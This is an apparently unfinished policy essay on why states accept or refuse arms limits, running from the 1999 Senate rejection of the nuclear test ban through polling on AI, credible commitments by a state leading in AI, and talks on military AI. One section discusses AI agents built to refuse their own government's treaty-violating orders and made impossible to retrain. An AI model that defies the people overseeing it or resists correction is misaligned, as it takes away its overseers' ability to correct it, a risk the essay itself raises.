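In September 1996 the United States signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions. By then countries had set off more than 2,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). The United States had set off more than half of them, and China 45. Weapons designers can check computer simulations against records of past explosions, so a permanent halt would have left the United States with the best data in the world and stopped other countries from gathering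 more. One senator made much the same case in the 1999 debate, arguing in a speech reproduced by govinfo that the United States had "an enormous lead on nuclear weapons" and would be safer if testing were limited.

The CTBT would therefore have bound all its members equally while helping to preserve the American lead. If leading states refused only limits that threatened their advantage, the Senate should have approved this one easily. The treaty's opponents objected mainly that other countries might cheat without being caught and that American weapons might stop working.

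Earthquake sensors can detect a large underground explosion almost anywhere, but they may miss a very small one or fail to distinguish it from an earthquake or a chemical blast. Opponents expected the United States to obey the treaty while Russia or China tested in secret. Supporters replied that tiny tests would teach a new nuclear power little and that the treaty provided for inspections at short notice. This was a good answer for new nuclear powers but a weaker one for Russia and China, which had enough experience to learn something from small tests. Inspections are one of the best ways to detect cheating, but they cannot begin until 44 named countries, including the United States, ratify the treaty. The Senate's refusal to join because cheating was hard to detect therefore helped to block them.

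The objection about reliability was that warheads age. Their plutonium, explosives and electronics change over time, and engineers sometimes have to replace old parts with slightly different ones. Opponents feared that after enough small changes nobody could be sure a weapon would work. Instead of tests, the Clinton administration offered a $4.5 billion annual programme of inspection, laboratory experiments and simulation. That programme was young in 1999, so senators had some reason to doubt it. But other countries' warheads age too, so ageing was a poor reason to think the United States would have lost its lead. John Warner, a Republican who opposed the treaty as written, said there was "no technical urgency" to resume testing, according to International Information Programs. The American weapons laboratories have since assessed the arsenal every year without an explosive test.

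### How the vote came about

Republicans controlled the Senate, and Jesse Helms, who chaired its Foreign Relations Committee, had long refused to hold hearings on the treaty. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators wrote to the majority leader, Trent Lott, to demand hearings. The Acronym Institute describes weeks of further pressure led by Senator Byron Dorgan, after which Lott and Helms suddenly reversed course and scheduled a vote. The Democrats did not yet have the votes to approve the treaty.

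The hearings lasted three days, with only one session in the Foreign Relations Committee. *Senate Moves Toward Rejection of Treaty* (International Information Programs, 1999) reports that leaders of both parties then tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001. Warner also wanted a delay, because he worried about how other nations would interpret an outright rejection. The effort to postpone the vote failed on the last day.

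Some opponents did not want to leave the CTBT pending, because a country that has signed a treaty is not supposed to defeat its purpose in the meantime. A paper printed in the Congressional Record (1999) asked whether Republicans would let the treaty "continue to bind the United States". The paper called opposition from Richard Lugar, a Republican respected on arms control, the treaty's "kiss-of-death".

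On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty by 51 votes to 48, with one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voting "present". The treaty was the first arms control agreement the Senate had turned down in the nuclear age, according to *Senate Rejection of Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved* (Dannheisser, 1999).

Seven years earlier, 68 senators had voted to end testing. Republicans accounted for 13 of the 20 votes lost since then, as their support fell from 17 to 4 while Democratic support fell from 51 to 44. The treaty was a bigger commitment than the moratorium because it was permanent and because India and Pakistan had tested weapons in 1998. Ratification would also have been a victory for Bill Clinton, whom House Republicans had impeached ten months before the vote.

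### Why public support was not enough

Polls showed large majorities in favor of the treaty, but few of those supporters were paying attention to the Senate vote. Pew Research Center's *Senate Test Ban Vote Little Noticed, Less Understood* (1999) found that half the public had not noticed the Senate's decision and only one person in ten had heard a lot about the reasons for it. A senator risks very little by defying voters on something they have not noticed, whereas party leaders and donors notice every vote.

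The two-thirds rule made this worse. After the president signs a treaty and sends it to the Senate, the Foreign Relations Committee can hold hearings or take no action. If the treaty reaches the full Senate, members may attach conditions before they vote. The president can ratify it only if two thirds of those voting consent. The House has no vote. If all 100 senators take part, 34 can block a treaty, and because each state has two senators, those 34 could in theory come from states with about 7% of the population.

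Presidents can avoid the rule with an executive agreement. Congress approves some of these by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it did the 1972 Interim Agreement on missile launchers. Others rest on the president's own authority. A 1961 law forbids the president to limit American armaments in a militarily significant way without a treaty or an act of Congress, though a president's lawyers might argue that commercial AI is not an armament. A serious limit on AI would probably need an act of Congress anyway, because it would have to bind private companies.

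Agreements that rest on one president's authority are also easy for the next one to drop. Barack Obama joined the Paris climate agreement without asking the Senate, Donald Trump left it, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump left again. The two-thirds rule in the Senate makes it hard for the United States to accept a limit, but it doesn't make the limit much harder to abandon. George W. Bush left the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved, on his own authority.

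### Why hawks have an easier time

People often say that only Nixon could go to China, because nobody could accuse a lifelong anti-communist of being soft on communism. By the same logic, hawks, who generally favour military strength, should find it easier to sell arms control than doves, who favour negotiation. *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018) examines whether this is true of presidents seeking approval for a treaty. It combines a formal model of ratification with qualitative evidence from past agreements. The first version of the model has no concessions, while the second allows a dovish president to offer senators something in return for support.

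Most voters cannot judge a treaty's details, so they look at who supports it. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Suppose half of all possible treaties are good for the country. A hawk signs 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones, while a dove signs all the good ones and 70% of the bad ones. A well-informed centrist senator endorses 90% of the good treaties and 20% of the bad treaties that the dove signs.

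| Who supports the treaty | Share of good treaties they support | Share of bad treaties they support | Chance that a treaty they support is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hawkish president | 80% | 10% | 89% |
| Dovish president | 100% | 70% | 59% |
| Dovish president and informed senator | 90% | 14% | 87% |

The senator's endorsement removes almost all of the dove's disadvantage. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz concluded that doves do face a credibility gap but can close it this way. However, the senator knows the endorsement is valuable and can demand concessions in return, usually more military spending or new weapons. These concessions are the "ratification premium" of the paper's title.

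The theory fits the test bans well. To win support, Kennedy promised vigorous underground testing. Clinton offered the stockpile programme but failed to win over Lugar, the kind of senator whose endorsement could have reassured others. In 2010 Obama also made a concession, promising about $85 billion over ten years for the nuclear weapons complex, and the Senate approved the New START treaty with Russia by 71 votes to 26.

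The wider evidence that hawks do better is mixed. Kreps and colleagues point out that some studies find leaders acting against their reputations, while others find them acting in line with them. A hawk who kept signing arms control agreements would also lose the reputation of being a hawk.

If the pattern holds for AI, a president known for toughness on China could win support for a treaty with fewer concessions to skeptics at home than a successor known for caution would need. The successor might have to promise more military AI or tighter controls on chip exports, and either could offset some of the restraint the treaty was meant to provide.

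### The moratorium since 2025

The testing moratorium has continued for 27 years since the 1999 vote. The original legal ban probably ended in May 1998, when India's tests met the condition that Congress wrote into the 1992 law, but successive presidents have continued the moratorium as policy.

On 29 October 2025 Trump announced that he had instructed the Department of War, as he had renamed the Defense Department, to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, pointed out that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests nuclear weapons, and that it does so constantly without nuclear explosions. Some people thought Trump wanted explosions, others thought he meant missile tests, and statements from the vice president and the defence secretary did not settle the question.

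Experts interviewed in Losey's *Experts* (2025) expected that if the United States resumed full nuclear tests, other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up with it. The same argument for the CTBT had failed to persuade the Senate in 1999.

Members of Congress responded within days. Dina Titus, a representative from Nevada, where the United States used to test nuclear weapons, introduced a bill on 31 October to prohibit explosive tests. Five senators followed on 5 November with the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025), which would require a vote of Congress before a test. Titus said in *Rep. Titus Statement on Passage of the FY26 National Defense Authorization Act* that the annual defence law included parts of her bill. In June 2026 another Nevada representative, Steven Horsford, offered an amendment that would allow tests only after a foreign test or for a technical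 need, and only with at least 180 days' notice to Congress.

In early 2026 the United States accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test at Lop Nur in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the CTBT, says the data from international and other civilian sensors are inconclusive. China and Russia deny testing, according to the Associated Press's *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states’ refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Opponents of the treaty had predicted this kind of dispute in 1999, though inspectors might have settled it if the treaty had been in force.

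By October 2026 the United States had still not resumed nuclear explosive tests. On 30 September its nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pushing for the United States and China to visit each other's nuclear sites. Russia's foreign ministry called Trump's instruction a direct threat to the moratorium, but added that Russia was still observing its own, according to RT's *Захарова* (2026).

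### What Americans want done about AI

People who worry about AI may not support rules at home, and even those who do may not want a treaty with China. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll from the same month in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Majorities of both parties chose "too fast" (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans).

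Support for domestic rules is at least as strong. Quinnipiac found that 86% wanted companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. 47% wanted American companies to slow down, and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

Some answers change when poll questions mention China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) reports that most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead. But *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, while respondents split over whether to slow down and perhaps fall behind. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. The lead still matters less to the public than to many people in Washington.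 In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 43% called American leadership in AI extremely or very important. According to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), slightly under half of adults in the AP-NORC poll said the same of competition with China, compared with about eight in ten for keeping AI under human control.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports that 68% of voters support it. That figure probably depends a lot on wording. Only 30% in the Quinnipiac poll chose to stop development, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. The bill is closer to the 1992 moratorium than to the CTBT because it would need only ordinary majorities,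 though in practice the Senate usually requires 60 votes. It would also need the signature of a president who opposes slowing down.

Support for a treaty is much harder to judge, because it depends on both trust in China and fear of AI. In an earlier poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, 74% of Americans, including 66% of Democrats, did not trust China's Communist Party to comply with an agreement limiting AI. This distrust is a serious problem for any treaty that relies on promises. The poll is weaker evidence about support for a treaty with good verification, which could appeal to people who would accept a slowdown if they were sure China was slowing down too.

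AI also has a better chance than the test ban had of getting voters' attention. Data centres featured in several major races before the 2026 midterm elections, and 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, so no party has yet made the issue its own. But people object to living near data centres for reasons that have little to do with the risks of powerful AI. Politicians could move the buildings or make the companies pay for their own electricity without restricting the AI systems. Similarly, when nuclear tests moved underground in 1963, much of the public stopped worrying about them.

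### Leaders without a Senate to persuade

A leading state that is not a democracy can accept a limit faster because it has no hostile legislature to win over, but it can also drop one faster. In 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would end an informal three-year pause in testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later despite protest abroad.

Public opinion eventually restricted Soviet testing. A mass movement in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union had tested for forty years, forced the government to shut down its main site there. Testing moved to the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya, but according to Arms Control Today, the government carried out only one more test there, in October 1990, amid international protests. People living near the Kazakh site had suffered from fallout since 1949 with no way to object. The protesters could organise only because Gorbachev had relaxed controls on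 speech, and the government they faced was already losing control.

China's government can suppress a campaign against AI more easily than Gorbachev's could suppress the Kazakh campaign against nuclear testing, but it does not ignore anger about daily life. In late 2022 it dropped its strict Covid rules soon after street protests against them. Mass unemployment or a visible accident caused by AI might also lead it to change policy. A secret military project would not, because citizens cannot protest against something they do not know about. American voters would have the same problem with a secret American project, but Congress can ask questions and cut off funding.

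## Whether a dominant state can make a promise that lasts

The United States kept the naval limits of 1922 until Japan left the treaty. It abandoned its limit on missile defence in 2002, when Russia had become too weak to punish it for leaving. A state with a decisive advantage in AI would have even less to fear from breaking its word, and its rivals can foresee this. They may disbelieve whatever it promises while it is still getting stronger, and act before its lead becomes decisive.

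### Why a growing lead makes promises hard to believe

Wars destroy people and property, so there is always some peaceful settlement that would leave both sides better off. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) asks why states sometimes fight anyway, even when each knows exactly how strong the other is. One answer is that power may be shifting too fast. A state that is about to grow stronger can offer its rival a generous settlement, but once it is stronger it will want better terms. Nobody can hold it to the old ones, so the rival fights while it still has a chance.

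For example, suppose a leader and its rival are dividing something worth 100, and a war would destroy 20 of it. Today each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 80 = 40 to either of them. AI will soon raise the leader's chance to 90%. War will then be worth 0.9 × 80 = 72 to the leader, so it will settle for no less than 72, and the rival will get at most 28. The rival does better by attacking now. Both would prefer a permanent split of 55 to 45, but the leader cannot make its rival believe that it would keep to 55. The leader would therefore gain 15 by accepting a limit that its rival believed.

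In Powell's model, attacking is worthwhile only if the shift in the odds of winning is large compared with the damage a war would do. If war destroyed 60 of the 100 at stake instead of 20, attacking today would be worth only 20 to the rival, while waiting would leave it with as much as 64. If war would destroy half or more of what is at stake, no shift in the odds makes an attack worthwhile, provided both sides care mainly about the long run. Countries with nuclear weapons can't rely on this result if one of them might gain a decisive advantage, because it assumes that a later war would be as destructive as one today, and a decisive advantage would let the leader win later with almost no destruction. If the leader could take 98 of the 100, the rival would have 2 left, so it would do better to attack today, even in a war worth only 20 to it. Rivals therefore have much more reason to attack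 if they expect the leader to gain a decisive advantage than if they expect only a longer lead.

Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, suggests that a rising state can solve this problem by giving up some of its strength now, rather than promising how it will use that strength later. In his model, shifts in power never cause war as long as states can bargain over weapons and other sources of power. One of his examples is less encouraging than he intends, because Germany declared war on France four days after the French prime minister ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border on 30 July 1914.

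Chadefaux accepts that such bargains can fail because of third parties, domestic politics or the difficulty of separating military power from other things. His basic model also assumes that weapons are useful only for fighting, which is a poor fit for AI. If the United States gave up data centres to reassure China, it would also lose medical research and economic growth, and be weaker against everyone else.

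### How likely is an attack?

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang take the danger very seriously. Their central idea, as Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) describe it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, is "mutually assured AI malfunction", under which rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance. By contrast, Zachary Burdette and three colleagues at the research organisation RAND examined six ways AI might lead to war, including preventive war, and according to RAND they think a major war is unlikely. Leaders usually try to calm crises, and nuclear weapons discourage aggression whatever AI does to the balance of power.

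Some of this disagreement is about what counts as an attack. A nuclear war would destroy far more than half of what the two countries are fighting over, but a computer virus in a data centre would destroy very little, so in Powell's terms a much smaller shift in power could justify using one. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, lists missile strikes, hacking, sabotage and assassination as possible methods. The covert ones are hard to trace and therefore hard to deter. Threatening to damage the attacker's AI programme in return may not deter it either, because a state that is losing the race might welcome damage to both programmes.

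The quieter methods may also achieve little. Mueller points out that the American AI industry is so large and spread out that a few small strikes would not cripple it. The attacks China would be willing to risk may be too weak to stop the United States, and stronger ones could start a nuclear war. China could instead let the Americans develop advanced AI first, then steal the results and put them to better use. It might also doubt that Washington would ever control what a private company had built. For these reasons the RAND view of major war seems more convincing, but it is less reassuring about sabotage.

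In *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, Burdette and Hiwot Demelash also compare motives for a preventive attack. They judge the probability of war to be low, but consider an attack to preserve a monopoly more likely than one to prevent a monopoly, so the leader may be the more likely attacker. This fits the late 1940s, when American generals argued for bombing Soviet atomic plants before the Soviet Union had a weapon. To calm its rivals, a leader would therefore have to persuade them both that it would not crush them while they were behind and that it would let them catch up.

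Fear of a preventive attack played little part in any of the limits the United States accepted between 1922 and 1996, so the case for this motive is still mostly theoretical. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr (2026) proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience, preferring not to rely on threats of attack at all.

### How a leader could show restraint

Patell and Guest examine assurance in detail, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not threaten their survival, even if AI made it easy to do so. The United States would still build powerful AI, so the promise would only limit how it used its advantage.

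A state's promise to limit itself faces two difficulties. The first, which Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that matters to the United States today might not matter once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. The second, the type-shift problem, is that the people making the promise may lose office, or may come to want different things once dominance is within reach. Even a completely sincere president cannot guarantee that a successor will keep the promise, and perhaps cannot guarantee still wanting to keep it five years later.

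A state can make a promise it doesn't mean, so one that wants to be believed usually has to give something up to show it is sincere. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of these actions, known as costly signals.

| Signal | When the leader pays | Example | Does breaking the promise cost more than keeping it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that would damage its reputation | Yes |
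| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems respect other countries' sovereignty | No |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | The yearly cost of continuing that work | No |
| Reducible costs | Now, with a refund for keeping the promise | Assets deposited with a third party | Yes |

Suppose the leader deposits assets worth 30, which it will lose if it attacks its rival. Today an attack would gain it only 10, so the deposit deters it. Once it is dominant, an aggressive leader would gain 100 by crushing the rival, leaving it 70 better off even after losing the deposit. A deposit worth at least 100 would be needed to deter even an aggressive leader, and the rival would then not need to know the leader's intentions.

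No sunk cost, however large, can show a rival that the leader will restrain itself. Suppose a frightened rival will start a war that costs the leader 50 unless the leader first spends 40 it cannot recover, as a sign of good faith. A restrained leader would pay, because 40 is less than 50. An aggressive leader would have even more reason to pay, because it would avoid the war and later gain 100 from dominance, leaving it 60 ahead. It would pay up to 150, so any payment large enough to deter it would far exceed the 50 that a restrained leader would accept. The rival therefore learns nothing from the payment about which kind of leader it faces. Instalment costs fail for the same reason.

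Public pledges give a state more to lose by betrayal, but probably not much more. American voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary if the United States gains from it. Other governments normally punish a cheat by refusing to deal with it later, but a dominant state might no longer need them. Patell and Guest think the damage to its reputation would still deter it somewhat, since a country that could prosper peacefully might not want to rule as a tyrant, but they do not expect that to be enough by itself.

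### Removing the option

The leader could also try to make the attack impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. For example, it could build AI systems that lack the ability to design overwhelming weapons, or that refuse to design them no matter who asks. If this worked, the size of the penalty would no longer matter.

A state that tried to make its promise last by building the limits into its AI systems would face serious obstacles. Developers cannot yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably. Rivals would have to check the systems they knew about and be confident that no secret ones existed. A system that refused to design weapons might still make discoveries in physics or chemistry that people could turn into weapons without its help. AI systems also increasingly help to build their successors, so each generation would have to pass the limits on to the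 next.

### When rivals are unsure

All this assumes the hardest case, in which the rival is sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage and suspects the leader would use it. Patell and Guest conclude that a believable promise would then be difficult to make, though perhaps possible with a great deal of political effort and some technical breakthroughs. They are more hopeful about rivals that are less sure.

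In their model, a rival attacks when the chance that the leader will crush it exceeds its loss from war divided by its loss from being crushed. If those losses are 20 and 100, the threshold is 20%. Suppose the rival sees a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that the leader would get it and an 80% chance that the leader would use it. The product is about 34%, so the rival attacks. If the leader's efforts cut the last figure to 45%, the product falls to about 19% and the rival waits. If the rival had been certain that a decisive advantage was possible and that the leader would get it, the leader would have had to cut the last figure to 20%.

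Even weak signals of restraint can help if a rival is close to the threshold for attacking. They may need to work for only a few years, until the rival catches up or finds another source of strength. But if rivals doubt that AI can give a decisive advantage, they are less likely to attack even if the leader does nothing. Restraint is easiest to demonstrate then, when the leader needs it least. It could make the most difference when rivals are worried about such an advantage but not yet convinced of it.

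As an easy first step, Mueller suggests that the leading state stop exaggerating what AI will do for its armed forces. The American government could do this, but AI companies raise money by promising enormous changes, and foreign governments listen to those companies too.

### Victors that bound themselves

A dominant state may want a weaker state's help, though the game theory above treats the weaker state mainly as a possible attacker. *After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2000) studies countries that have just won a major war and have far more power than anyone else. Such a country can dominate the others, withdraw, or build institutions with them. Weaker states fear both domination and abandonment. If the winner accepts rules about how it will use its power, they have a reason to join its institutions instead of resisting, and the arrangement may last after the winner's advantage has shrunk.

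Ikenberry compares this to a constitution, under which the losers of an election can accept defeat because the winners cannot take everything. He thinks leading states have relied on institutions in this way since 1815, and the United States most of all between 1944 and 1951, when it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods financial institutions. His best evidence is that the United States' allies did not form a coalition against it after the Cold War, even though it was further ahead of its nearest rival than any leading state had been for three centuries. He also argues that Soviet leaders accepted a united Germany inside NATO partly because Western institutions made the West less likely to exploit Soviet weakness.

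Critics usually reply that, on important matters, the institutions bound everyone except the United States. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that institutions such as NATO and the World Trade Organization bind states in the way Ikenberry claims. Ikenberry concedes that Washington tried to lock other countries in while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible", but maintains that the institutions still set some limits on American power.

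The history of the atomic bomb supports Ikenberry's critics. The UN Charter gave the United States a veto over any penalty against it, and none of the institutions it helped to found decided how many atomic bombs it could make. During the period Ikenberry admires, the United States also negotiated an end to Britain's right to veto the use of those bombs. His argument is stronger for trade and alliances, where the United States needed other countries' cooperation every day.

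Ikenberry's argument is also hard to apply to a lasting advantage in AI. He describes a leader that gives up short-term gains for long-term ones, which makes most sense if it expects its power to fade. A state that expected to stay ahead permanently would have much less reason to make concessions in return for other countries' consent. He also thinks democracies can bind themselves to one another more firmly than other states can, but China, the rival the United States most needs to reassure, is not a democracy. A leader that doubted its lead would last could still follow his advice if it acted before its rivals caught up.

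### Promises the leader can take back

A treaty's withdrawal clause protects the other members only if they can respond during the notice period, which was six months for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Six months was long enough to plan a response to a missile shield that would take years to build. It might be far too short if the leading state could train a much stronger AI system in that time, or had secretly trained one before giving notice.

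A treaty can also include an automatic penalty. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, any participant could report a serious violation to the Security Council, and UN sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could therefore veto continued relief for Iran but not the return of sanctions, which reversed the effect of the veto that Baruch had wanted to remove. A similar agreement on AI would need a penalty that still hurt a dominant state, and nobody has yet found one.

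The United States could also bind itself through its own laws. Patell and Guest suggest that Congress require the president to consult it before a disarming attack. Such a law would need careful wording. A bill introduced in 2014 covered combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or was likely to last, more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in an hour. Government lawyers have already argued that the air strikes on Libya in 2011 and Syria in 2018 fell outside limits on the president's war powers. A well-worded law would give members of Congress a chance to object, but it would reassure China only if China expected them to object.

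### Assets in other hands

The leader would find it harder to take back something that another country held. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. The United States could leave them there indefinitely because it would still benefit from them day to day, whereas with an ordinary deposit it could wait for its money back and then attack.

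The leader might still try to take the chips by force, but it would have to attack the host and the rival at once, because the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack on the rival. A harder problem is that the United States would have to put so much of its computing power abroad that losing it would outweigh the benefits of dominance. It would also need a host that its rival trusted, that would not steal the models, and that would destroy the chips despite American pressure not to. No government has offered to be the host. Because AI might make money and chips plentiful, Patell and Guest also mention depositing historical artefacts, which would stay scarce, but a government seems unlikely to give up world domination to get them back.

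Mueller considers deliberately leaving American data centres open to attack, so that rivals could punish the United States if it misbehaved. This needs no host, but it conflicts with protecting the same data centres from a preventive attack. It would also be hard to arrange, because private companies own most of the centres.

### Limits built into machines

Engineers could build the limit into the weapons. A missile could disable itself if it crossed a certain border, or a defensive system could fire only after an enemy attack. Rivals would need proof that nobody had removed the restriction and that the leading state had few weapons without it. A machine can apply a rule about location fairly easily, but a rule against striking first is much harder because the machine has to determine who started the war, and both sides would have reason to deceive it.

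AI chips may be a better place for a limit, because fewer factories make them. Aarne and Petrie propose chips with a tamper-resistant processor that would block forbidden computations. The processor would accept new rules only if all or most members of an agreement had signed them cryptographically. If a president announced that the United States was leaving the agreement, the chips would still apply the old rules. The country could escape the rules by making unrestricted chips, but that would take time, and no state currently has a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips.

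Such chips could enforce two different promises. Under a sovereignty guarantee, the leader would keep improving its AI but would not develop anything that threatened other countries' survival. Under a balance-of-power guarantee, no state could get far ahead of the others. Aarne and Petrie expect leaders to strongly prefer the first. Laggards have good reason to insist on the second while they still have leverage. If they accept the first and the leader later invents a dangerous weapon that the drafters of the rules did not foresee, they may be too far behind to respond.

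Existing commercial security chips are not trustworthy enough for this. Governments would worry that another country had hidden a weakness in the design, as people have suspected the US National Security Agency of doing with encryption standards. They could design the chips together, or pass every operation through two processors, one from each bloc. They would also need inspectors in the factories and a register of older chips without the restrictions. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart one in every thousand finished devices. If someone slipped 1,000 doctored devices through the factory, this test would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one, so other checks would still be needed.

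Designing rules that a chip can enforce is harder than designing the chip. A chip can measure how much computing a training run uses, but it cannot easily detect whether the resulting model will be used for medical or military purposes. Aarne and Petrie think chips might enforce a few simple prohibitions, while governments might check compliance with the other rules by sharing test results.

### AI systems that follow treaties

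An AI system can interpret much vaguer rules than a chip can. In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose AI agents that obey their government's instructions except when an instruction would break a particular treaty. As these agents took over more military, intelligence and economic work, a government that wanted to violate the treaty would find that they refused to help. Rivals would not have to watch everything the agents did if they could check that the agents were built to refuse. The agents could follow the treaty's purpose as well as its wording, which would make loopholes harder to exploit.

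Companies already train AI models to follow written principles, so the idea is not far-fetched. But the leader could undo that training more easily than it could replace its chips. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. Rivals would therefore need to know that nobody had altered the model since they last checked it, and that the government had no other model to use instead. Restricted chips could help by blocking altered versions, but the promise would then depend on the chips again.

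Governments would also have to agree on who decides what a treaty means. If each country trained its own agents to interpret a treaty, it could train them to read it in the country's favor, as Reagan's lawyers read the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider special tribunals to settle such questions, but the leading state would have to accept rulings that went against it.

Making the agents impossible to retrain would solve part of this problem but create another. Developers want to be able to correct an AI system whose goals turn out to be wrong, and Patell and Guest warn that a lasting guarantee would probably mean suppressing that ability. A mistake in the treaty, or in how the agents understood it, would then last as long as the promise.

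## Military AI: declarations instead of treaties

No government has yet tried to make a promise credible by building it into chips or AI agents. The leading military powers have reached agreement about AI in war only through public declarations, summit texts and an understanding between two presidents, none of which is known to create a legal obligation. Most of the dispute has been over autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention.

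The United States preferred non-binding commitments to treaties well before the second Trump administration. In 2021, other governments in Geneva asked for binding rules on autonomous weapons. According to Packet Storm's *US Rejects Calls For Regulating Or Banning Killer Robots*, the American official Josh Dorosin told them the best way forward was a "non-binding code of conduct".

### The American declaration of 2023

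In February 2023 the State Department presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a summit in The Hague, and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it pledge to use military AI in line with international law and to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses. They also pledge to test systems throughout their working lives, train the people who operate them, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not.

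The declaration has no inspectors or penalties, and each state judges its own compliance. Breaking Defense (2023) describes the first version, from February, as a set of best practices based on Pentagon policies, so the United States was promising to do roughly what it already did. The declaration could still change the behaviour of endorsers that had no such policies. The February version's most specific commitment was to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, but the November version left this out.

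A State Department spokesman told Breaking Defense that the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument. American officials feared that a treaty would hold back useful technology in the countries that obeyed it. They also thought it would not cover dangers outside autonomous weapons, such as faulty intelligence-analysis software. The second point is fair, since the declaration covers all military AI and the proposed treaty would not. But the United States could have supported a treaty on autonomous weapons and a declaration on everything else.

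### Summits that fewer governments endorsed

The Hague meeting was the first of three summits on responsible AI in the military domain. About 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed its call to action. A similar number endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in September 2024, but China did not. In A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed a list of 20 principles, and both the United States and China declined.

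The principles had no legal force. They called for human responsibility, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Washington had proposed much of this three years earlier. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the problem a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want restrictions on military AI but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that signing a declaration has no consequences. A government that signs one gives its allies, its critics and its own officers a text to quote back at it, and perhaps the two leading powers wanted to avoid even that. The Trump administration's general dislike of multilateral statements may explain the American refusal just as well, but not the Chinese one.

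### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons with 152 states in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024). The resolution asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views. The United States voted for it, Russia voted against it and China abstained.

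On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee voted on a stronger text, calling on the members of a weapons convention in Geneva to "advance to negotiations on an instrument". *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports 163 votes in favour, 5 against and 9 abstentions. This time the United States voted no, alongside Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel. China abstained, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026), a Japanese news site.

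The text did not specify a binding instrument. In 2024 the United States had told the UN that the expert group in Geneva was working towards "the ultimate goal of producing an instrument". By 2026 the United States had a different president, and the question had moved from collecting views to starting negotiations. Either change could explain why the United States said no.

### Geneva, 16 to 21 November 2026

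The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a framework to which states add protocols on particular weapons. Each protocol binds only the states that join it. In 1995 the members banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal.

The members did not vote on whether they wanted a binding instrument, so counts of support differ. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour halfway through the conference, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, gives more than 100.

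Delegates arrived with three proposals for what the expert group should do next. Nihon Jiji Shimbun set them beside the decision that the conference finally took:

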